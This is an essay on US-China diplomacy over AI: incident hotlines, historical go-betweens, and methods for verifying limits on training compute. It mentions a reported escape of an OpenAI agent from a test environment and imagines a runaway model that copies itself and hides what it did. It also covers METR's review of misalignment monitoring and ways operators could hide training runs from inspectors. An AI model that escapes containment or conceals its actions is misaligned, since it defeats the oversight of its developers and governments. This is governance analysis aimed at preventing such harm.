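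The incident reporting that the scientists proposed in Venice resembles the notification mechanism that Trump and Xi agreed to explore two years later. The resemblance is weak evidence that the scientists influenced the agreement, because governments already warn each other about missile tests and nuclear accidents and could have copied those arrangements. They also had a new reason to want such a mechanism in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and got into outside systems, an incident Gryazin mentions. The dialogues may still have helped by giving Chinese and American advisers a shared vocabulary for such events before their presidents discussed them.

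## Crisis messages about AI and the US-China incident channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, seven months after scientists from both countries met at Ditchley Park. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, chaired the talks with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the two sides' consensus as very limited.

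Beijing saw the Geneva talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That August, China announced that a second round would follow, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports. But neither the channel nor Center's post outlasted the Biden administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

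In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement gave neither government a way to check whether the other was complying, but the Asia Society later called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to hold new talks on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

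### Two accounts of one agreement

The Americans proposed the incident channel, an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng the weekend before Xi's return visit to Washington in September. Bessent afterwards told reporters that both sides had agreed to an emergency line. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked Guo to confirm this. Guo declined and suggested asking the department responsible, as Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026) reports.

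The White House published its version of the agreement late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two nearly identical passages together. In the American text, the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with its next exchange "by" November 2026. In the Chinese text, they "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue, with its next exchange "in" November. Both governments agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents, which the White House calls "SI incidents" and Beijing calls "AI incidents".

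The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, super intelligence. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention this. The difference in names matters because neither government has defined an incident. A person on duty in Beijing might think the channel covers any harmful failure of software that uses AI, while one in Washington might reserve it for the most advanced models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody knows what kind of notice the two sides would give each other. Seven weeks later, the governments still had not announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*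 (2026).

Each government also tried to limit what the agreement implied. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. When a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the mechanism looked more like Washington's idea than Beijing's, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

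The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel, because an AI system that breaks into another country's networks will probably look like a cyberattack at first. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has published a warning that one side could mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation.

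### November without a start date

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, but did not say when it would open.

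Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for more communication on the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xiong's report, from the Chinese state news agency, does not mention that agreement.

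Neither account mentions a session of the AI dialogue or a working incident line, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of either. The session may have taken place quietly, or these bodies may be slow to start, as the trade talks suggest. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the White House announced in September that the new Board of Trade was already operating. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) dates the board's first meeting, held by video, to 13 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

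Twice that autumn, Bessent described an agreement in more detail than Beijing would. He may have overstated what the Chinese accepted, or Beijing may publish less. Disagreement over what one side had said damaged the test ban talks of 1962. A witness whom both governments trusted could prevent such disagreement, as Cardinal Parolin did when he heard the American and Cuban promises in 2014. But two governments whose leaders are meeting four times in a year can more easily write and sign a joint text.

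### If Beijing picks up

If Washington and Beijing have a working line, they can talk whenever they like, and by Fey and Ramsay's theorem an intermediary who only carries messages adds almost nothing.

A third party with engineers might still be useful. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not disclose the explosion at its Chernobyl nuclear plant until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. That September governments adopted a convention under which a state must promptly notify any country that a nuclear accident could affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency can pass a report to a hundred governments at once and can tell a reactor failure from a faulty gauge. No such agency exists for AI, and neither the Holy See nor the ICRC has the staff to act as one.

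Other proposals depend on regular contact rather than an intermediary. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend standing meetings modelled on those the two militaries hold about encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they need a hotline. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology in California, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a communications system that would keep working in a crisis. A private body can provide that kind of technical help without anyone having to trust its judgment.

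Brookings published an argument that the next phase of talks could not deliver a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. The governments have since agreed to the mechanism, but so far not to any red lines.

### If nobody answers

A political dispute could interrupt an AI incident channel, as happened to the maritime meetings that Godek and Elmgren take as their model. China cancelled those meetings in August 2022, along with talks between senior commanders, because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the American House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The maritime meetings did not resume until April 2024.

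Telephone calls have also failed in past crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island and made an emergency landing there. For hours, the American ambassador could not get a senior Chinese official to take his calls. On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The Pentagon said it immediately requested a secure call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. The Chinese defence ministry replied that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

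So the equipment worked in 2023, and Beijing chose to refuse the call. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, where they don't want them. Refusing to talk is also an easy way to show displeasure. A third party can't remove either reason. It might let Beijing hear a message without being seen to accept a call, but the two governments had easier ways to do that. Their embassies stayed open throughout, and in May Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Vienna. Even so, high-level talks between the two militaries didn't resume until after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore them.

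An AI incident might go differently, because the caller may be the one at fault. Beijing has less reason to ignore an American who calls to admit a mistake than one who calls to complain. The more likely failure is that nobody calls. A government that has lost control of a model may not know it yet, may hope to fix the problem before anyone notices, or may fear that admitting it will reveal how advanced the model is. The Soviet Union had a direct line to Washington in 1986 and did not use it to report the Chernobyl accident.

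### If the two governments break off relations

The United States and Iran are an example of how governments exchange messages without embassies. Washington broke off relations in April 1980, and Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran since that year. Diplomats call a state in this role a protecting power, and both governments have to accept the state chosen.

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, in Baghdad. Within hours the Americans sent Iran a message through the Swiss embassy. The Wall Street Journal reported a week later that it arrived on an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room and urged Iran not to escalate, and that the Swiss ambassador hand-delivered it to the Iranian foreign minister, who was furious. On 8 January Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then told Washington through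 the Swiss that its retaliation was over. The foreign minister said much the same publicly on Twitter, and Trump did not strike back.

The Swiss probably helped, although restraint was also easier because Iran had warned Iraq of the attack beforehand and the missiles killed no Americans. The channel carried intentions quickly, but it could not carry facts that the sender did not have or would not admit. A few hours after the missile strike, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, apparently mistaking it for an American missile, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

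Switzerland could do this because it is a state with an embassy in Tehran, secure equipment and staff on duty at night. The Holy See has no embassy in Beijing. The ICRC has offices in both Beijing and Washington, but it carries messages mostly about the laws of war. If Washington and Beijing ever closed their embassies, they would most likely ask another government to carry messages, as they did before they had diplomatic relations. In 1970 and 1971 the president of Pakistan, which was friendly with both countries, carried the messages that led to Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing.

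### A model on the wrong network

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its research models had gained limited internet access, and that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Suppose a worse incident, in which an American laboratory finds that a model has been online for six hours and its logs record connections to computers in China. The table lists what Beijing would need to know, and the times in it are rough estimates.

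| What Beijing needs to know | How soon | How it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which computers the model reached, and when | Minutes | Compare the list with its own logs |
| Whether the model is still running or has copied itself | Minutes, with updates | Watch whether the connections stop |
| Whether anybody directed it | Hours, before Beijing chooses a response | Only indirectly |
| What Washington is doing about it | About a day | Look for visible steps, such as a halt to training |
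| How it happened | Weeks | Study the laboratory's findings |

The items in the top rows require very little trust. If Washington sends a list of affected machines, China's engineers can disconnect them whether or not they believe the accompanying explanation, because disconnecting a few machines does little harm if the warning is false.

It is much harder to establish who directed the model. An American intelligence agency whose operation had gone wrong would also blame a runaway model, because admitting to one is less embarrassing than admitting to an attack, so the confession alone proves little. It would be more convincing if it arrived before China had noticed anything, since an agency whose operation was still undetected would have no reason to confess, and more convincing still if the list included machines that China's own engineers had missed. A long halt to training would also help,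 since it is expensive for the laboratory and a government running a covert operation would not want to bear that expense.

None of these would be conclusive. An agency could sacrifice an operation it thought was about to fail, or use a real accident to hide a separate intrusion. Washington would also want to hold back details, such as the security flaw the model had used, and without them a warning looks more like a cover story. A capable model may have concealed some of what it did, in which case the laboratory would unknowingly send a false report.

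A cardinal or a Quaker could help with hardly any of this. They would have no logs to compare, and sending a list of network addresses through them would add nothing. They would also be slow. OpenAI says it can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In December 1978 Cardinal Samoré landed in Buenos Aires five days after Argentina and Chile had accepted the Pope's offer, which was quick for an envoy. The Vatican could telephone instead, but somebody would still have to get the message to the right ministry in the middle of the night.

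### Once the first day is over

The 2001 collision shows where a slower messenger might be useful. Washington and Beijing took eleven days to agree on a letter that let the American crew go home. China wanted an apology, and the Americans would not accept blame. In the letter, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the death of the Chinese pilot and for landing without permission, and each government described those words to its own public as it liked. Diplomats negotiated the wording themselves, but if relations had been worse, a private go-between could have asked each side which words it would accept before either leader was committed to any.

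An AI incident could easily produce the same quarrel. By then the engineers would have dealt with the model, and the two governments would be arguing about blame, compensation and what to tell the public. They might also have stopped talking. The Pope could write to both sides proposing that they resume the dialogue. Like the papal letters to Obama and Castro, this would commit neither government to anything, and either could accept the proposal without appearing to have asked first. If an incident during a war had shut down hospitals, the ICRC could raise it privately with whoever was responsible, which is close to its ordinary work.

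A go-between could also carry a leader's personal assurance that he had not ordered the intrusion. It would still be only the leader's word, but the messenger might make it slightly more credible. An American president caught lying through the Pope would risk angering the millions of American voters who revere him. Xi would face no such risk at home, so Washington would have less reason to believe an assurance he sent the same way.

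## Carrying or checking evidence about AI development

A recipient can test evidence, unlike a leader's assurance, if somebody gathers it and somebody else knows how to read it. Washington and Beijing have not agreed any limit on AI development, so there is no such limit to check yet. Their understanding of November 2026, that people should take part in decisions on major military operations, is too vague to verify. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it will work. But researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could check a limit on the training of AI models.

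### What inspectors would have to check

Most proposals limit *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than computer code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, but leave current applications alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling. The ceilings range from 10^24 operations, in the plan by Scher and colleagues, to 10^27.

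A government relying on such a ceiling needs to know where the other side's chips are, what they compute, and which models their owners train and release. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this checking into four tasks. Inspectors would confirm that a developer made its declared models the way it described. They would test those models for whatever the agreement requires, such as a low score on a test of how much they help with weapons. They would also check that known data centres do no undeclared work and that nobody has a hidden one.

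Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for these tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like electric current. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

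The table shows how ready each method is. The ratings draw on Baker and colleagues, and those for inspections draw on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations by developers | What each side admits to | Usable now, but needs other checks |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now; intrusive and labour-intensive |
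| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now for big sites |
| Power sensors | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps at what | Experimental |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | Needs new devices and new methods of analysis |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the chips did what the operator says | Needs trusted computers and defences against fakes |
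| Security features in chips | The chip's own record of its work | Some features are common, but cheats could get round them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever the staff know | Usable soonest, with uncertain results |

### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered site. The millions of chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

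Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, so inspectors would also search for buildings. A site with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type from 2022, draws roughly ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units for a thousand chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if its owner were deliberately hiding it.

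They add that only one open study supports the ten-megawatt figure and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and who would run the system.

### A month's work between two visits

Suppose inspectors have found a data centre with 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and in practice the operator gets 40% of that. Together they perform

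100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

At 4 × 10^19 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days. If inspectors come every three months on a known date, the operator can start the run as they leave and finish it two months before they return. If they come on a random day once a quarter, they have about a 32% chance of arriving during the run. Even then, they would see only busy chips, as they would expect.

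Lower ceilings are even harder to police. The same site would pass 10^25 operations in three days and 10^24 in seven hours. A site of 10,000 such chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would pass 10^24 in three days.

Inspectors therefore need a continuous record. This site can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in a quarter, and inspectors could check whether the declared work adds up to that total. A secret run of 10^26 operations would leave a gap of nearly a third. But if the inspectors' estimate of the total is 10% too low, the operator can hide 3 × 10^25 operations, three times a ceiling of 10^25. The 40% figure is also an estimate. An operator who persuaded inspectors that its chips reached only 30% could hide a quarter of their work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable figure among the unsolved problems.

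Power sensors could supply part of the record, because chips draw current in patterns that depend on what they are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from Nvidia H200 chips as they trained models, answered users' requests and did work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the experimenters hid training inside work declared as answering users' requests. A sensor is relatively easy to add to an existing data centre and does not reveal the operator's code, but it gives only indirect evidence.

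Network taps would capture much more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a group of chips. The fingerprint is a short code, computed from the data, that changes if the data changes. Inspectors could later ask the operator for some of the original data and check whether it matches the recorded codes. The method doesn't help find undeclared chips.

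Inspectors could check a training run by repeating parts of it. The operator would save the model's state at regular intervals, along with the data used. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, rerun them on a computer both sides trusted, and compare the results with the saved states.

Re-running a small random sample of the reported work would probably expose a large deception but could easily miss a small one. Suppose the operator hid a run that used a third of the quarter's capacity and covered the gap with invented work. Ten random re-runs would include some invented work 98% of the time. If the operator invented only 1% of the work, ten re-runs would include some of it about 10% of the time, and inspectors would need around 300 for a 95% chance. At this site, 1% of a quarter's work is still three times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

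These figures depend on a re-run always exposing a fake. But an operator might submit a program designed to look as though it needs more computing than it does, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors still lack good tests for this. Honest operators could also fail, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. Whoever repeats the work also needs the operator's code, data and model, which are what a rival most wants to steal.

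Dong Ting, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography already lets a developer prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the model or its data. This is correct, but for large training runs such proofs have required far more computing than the training itself.

How soon this might work depends on how hard governments try. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think rules on data centres could be verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. Chinese and Western scholars have also begun to study the question together. Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, surveyed the methods and concluded that they vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

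### What expert outsiders could not rule out

Checking compute shows how much training a model had, but not whether it is safe. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientists, warns that developers' reports on their own systems cannot replace outside checks. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has done some of the most thorough outside checks so far.

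In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

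Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were also often unsure how to interpret the evidence they had. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

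METR worked with a cooperative company, in a shared language, and had no hostile government to deal with. An American inspector at a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese inspector in San Francisco, would have none of these advantages. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, doubts that there is much to inspect yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims an auditor could confirm or refute. A go-between who passed on only METR's finding of "low risk" would leave out the reasons for it, which are the most important part.

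### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

A private group once helped with verification between rival powers. The Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the ground that it could not verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 Adrian DeWind of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, the agreement provided for three American seismic stations to monitor underground explosions. The project set up these stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and others around the American site in Nevada.

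*The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported in mid-July that seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, had placed about a dozen devices in rugged hills some 1,800 miles from Moscow, creating the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC told reporters that Soviet support had been strong.

Both governments limited what the scientists could do. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each explosion. The Reagan administration at first offered Soviet seismologists visas only if they also came to see its preferred method of measuring explosions, and the seismologists declined.

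The stations therefore never provided direct evidence for or against a Soviet violation. They recorded earthquakes, background noise and, in 1987, chemical explosions of ten to twenty tons that the project set off. The ground near Semipalatinsk turned out to be quiet and carried seismic waves very well, so a Soviet explosion would look larger at distant stations than an American one of the same size. Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty, and the new data supported scientists who thought Washington had been overestimating the size of Soviet tests.

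Amramina and Pilipenko write that this finding got stalled talks moving, and that the project achieved what politicians could not. The project probably helped, since it showed that Moscow would accept American instruments deep inside its territory. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, already wanted a test ban and was opening the country to inspection in other ways. In September 1986 his government accepted on-site inspections of military exercises in Europe.

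Like Norman Cousins, the NRDC was American and opposed nuclear testing, so it was not neutral either. It was useful because it could recruit university seismologists whose measurements other specialists could check, and because Washington could let the project go ahead without endorsing it.

A similar project on AI could begin with one willing data centre in each country, doing harmless work while engineers from both sides tested sensors and re-runs. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a similar lesson from the history of nuclear weapons. He urges experts to do the technical work before political conditions are right, and proposes an exchange among verification specialists.

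### Four jobs for a body without engineers

The Holy See or the ICRC could recruit experts, as the NRDC did, but would then depend on them. Either might still be useful in four jobs that need less technical judgment.

A go-between could name the inspectors. In 1962 the ICRC was ready to recruit them for the ships bound for Cuba, and its rules still let it suggest outside experts if every party asks. Someone would have to draw up a list of qualified people. Each government could strike off those it distrusted, and the go-between could choose from the rest by lot. The go-between would not need to know how a data centre works, and neither government could fill the team with its own supporters.

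The list of acceptable inspectors would be short, since most people who understand the largest data centres have worked for the companies that own them or for one of the two governments. Anthropic expects its own evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and a rival government would want much more independence than that. Governments might also reject the best inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had assigned to it.

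Hosting a joint laboratory suits a church better, though the Vatican could more easily host the meetings to plan one. Engineers from both countries need somewhere to take apart a network tap and check that it does only what it should. A good Cold War precedent is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which scientific bodies from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded in 1972. Austria provided a former imperial palace outside Vienna. The institute did not need secret material, but a verification laboratory would need advanced chips, and Washington would have to let Chinese engineers work on them. The host would also need guards and people who could tell whether a visitor had tampered with the equipment overnight.

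A trusted body could also hold sealed records, such as logs of what each data centre did, and open them only if a dispute arose. Cryptography has made much of this unnecessary. A developer can send its rival a fingerprint of its logs directly, which reveals nothing about them but would expose any later change. The two sides might still need a trusted body to hold the logs themselves, because otherwise the developer could claim to have lost them.

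Such an archive would attract thieves. In January 2022 the ICRC discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people. The ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022) says the victims included missing people, detainees, and families separated by war or disaster, and that the data came from at least 60 national societies. A later ICRC account (ICRC, 2022) calls the attack sophisticated. The hackers had been inside the servers for ten weeks before anyone noticed. The Soufan Center's *Cyber Attack on ICRC Jeopardizes Vast Personal Data* (2022) says the attack's scale and precision suggest that a state might have been responsible.

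Those records had little commercial value and belonged to an organisation with long experience of protecting them. The contents of a leading AI model would be worth billions of dollars and fit on a drive the size of a paperback. Each government could encrypt its records and keep the key, so that a thief could not read them, but it could then refuse to hand over the key in a dispute. Splitting the key between the government and the custodian would not solve this, since the government could withhold its part. To prevent this, the custodian would need to be able to open the records alone, but then anyone who broke into its systems could open them too.

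Sealed equipment is safer to hold. If both sides approved a network tap, a mediator could keep a few identical copies in a safe for inspectors to compare with the devices at each data centre. A thief would learn little from a copy, because both governments would already have the design. The inspectors would still need a microscope to make the comparison.

The remaining job for a mediator is to pass on a yes-or-no finding. Nuclear scientists have designed instruments that measure a warhead and show only a green or red light, so an inspector learns whether it is genuine without learning how it works. Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, spent several years from 2007 building such an instrument together. AI inspectors could likewise report only whether a site had kept within its limit, and a body both governments trusted could deliver the answer.

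An answer this short protects secrets but gives the recipient no way to judge it. Suppose one site in ten is cheating, and the check catches nine in ten cheating sites but wrongly fails one in twenty honest ones. In a thousand inspections, it would catch 90 cheating sites and wrongly accuse 45 honest ones, so a third of its accusations would be false. A government would want to see the evidence before acting on an accusation, and a go-between who could not explain that evidence would be no help at that point.

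Delivering a "no" would also damage the reputation for discretion of the ICRC or the Holy See, so the other government might trust a "yes" from either of them no more than a "yes" from any mediator that only wanted peace. The two governments could reduce the problem by having the inspectors send every result, good or bad, to both capitals at the same moment, which would leave the go-between no choice about what to report. Its role would end once it had named the inspectors. This would protect its reputation better, but it would hardly be carrying evidence.

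### Neutral states and technical agencies

A neutral state could do more of this work than a church. Switzerland and Singapore each have engineers, secure buildings, police and courts that can punish a spy, and embassies in both Washington and Beijing. But each also has companies that buy American chips and sell to China, so either power could put pressure on it.

Neutral states have already tried to inspect weapons in a conflict between the United States and China. The 1953 armistice in Korea, which American and Chinese commanders signed, forbade both sides to bring in more weapons. Teams from a commission of Swiss, Swedish, Polish and Czechoslovak members were supposed to watch the ports. The Poles and Czechoslovaks usually sided with the North, and the Swiss and Swedes often disagreed with them, so the commission could seldom reach a finding. In 1956 the American-led command ended inspections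 in the South, complaining that the North was rearming and obstructing the teams. Mozambique's joint commission did agree on what its inspectors had found, but the rebels ignored it.

A technical agency has its own specialists and a written duty to report. The IAEA combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, which is why *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and many other studies take the agency as a model for AI. If a state breaks the rules, the IAEA's board must report it to the United Nations Security Council. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel attacked Iran the next day, and within weeks Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency. An agency can also lose access by reporting honestly, but reporting is its job, and other governments expect it to carry on.

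The IAEA has not had to police the United States or China in this way. Both have nuclear weapons and let it inspect only civilian sites that they choose to offer. China never joined New START, the treaty that let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's nuclear bases, and which expired in February 2026. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can rebuild that kind of arms control among three nuclear powers. It thinks agreements on AI in nuclear weapons may have better prospects.

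If Washington and Beijing agree to limit AI, they will probably want their own engineers to do most of the checking, as the US Navy did with the missiles leaving Cuba, because each would trust its own people to report a violation. A neutral state could provide the laboratory, and a new agency could keep the records and settle technical disputes. The Vatican or the ICRC could help choose the agency's first inspectors, particularly if the two governments rejected each other's candidates.
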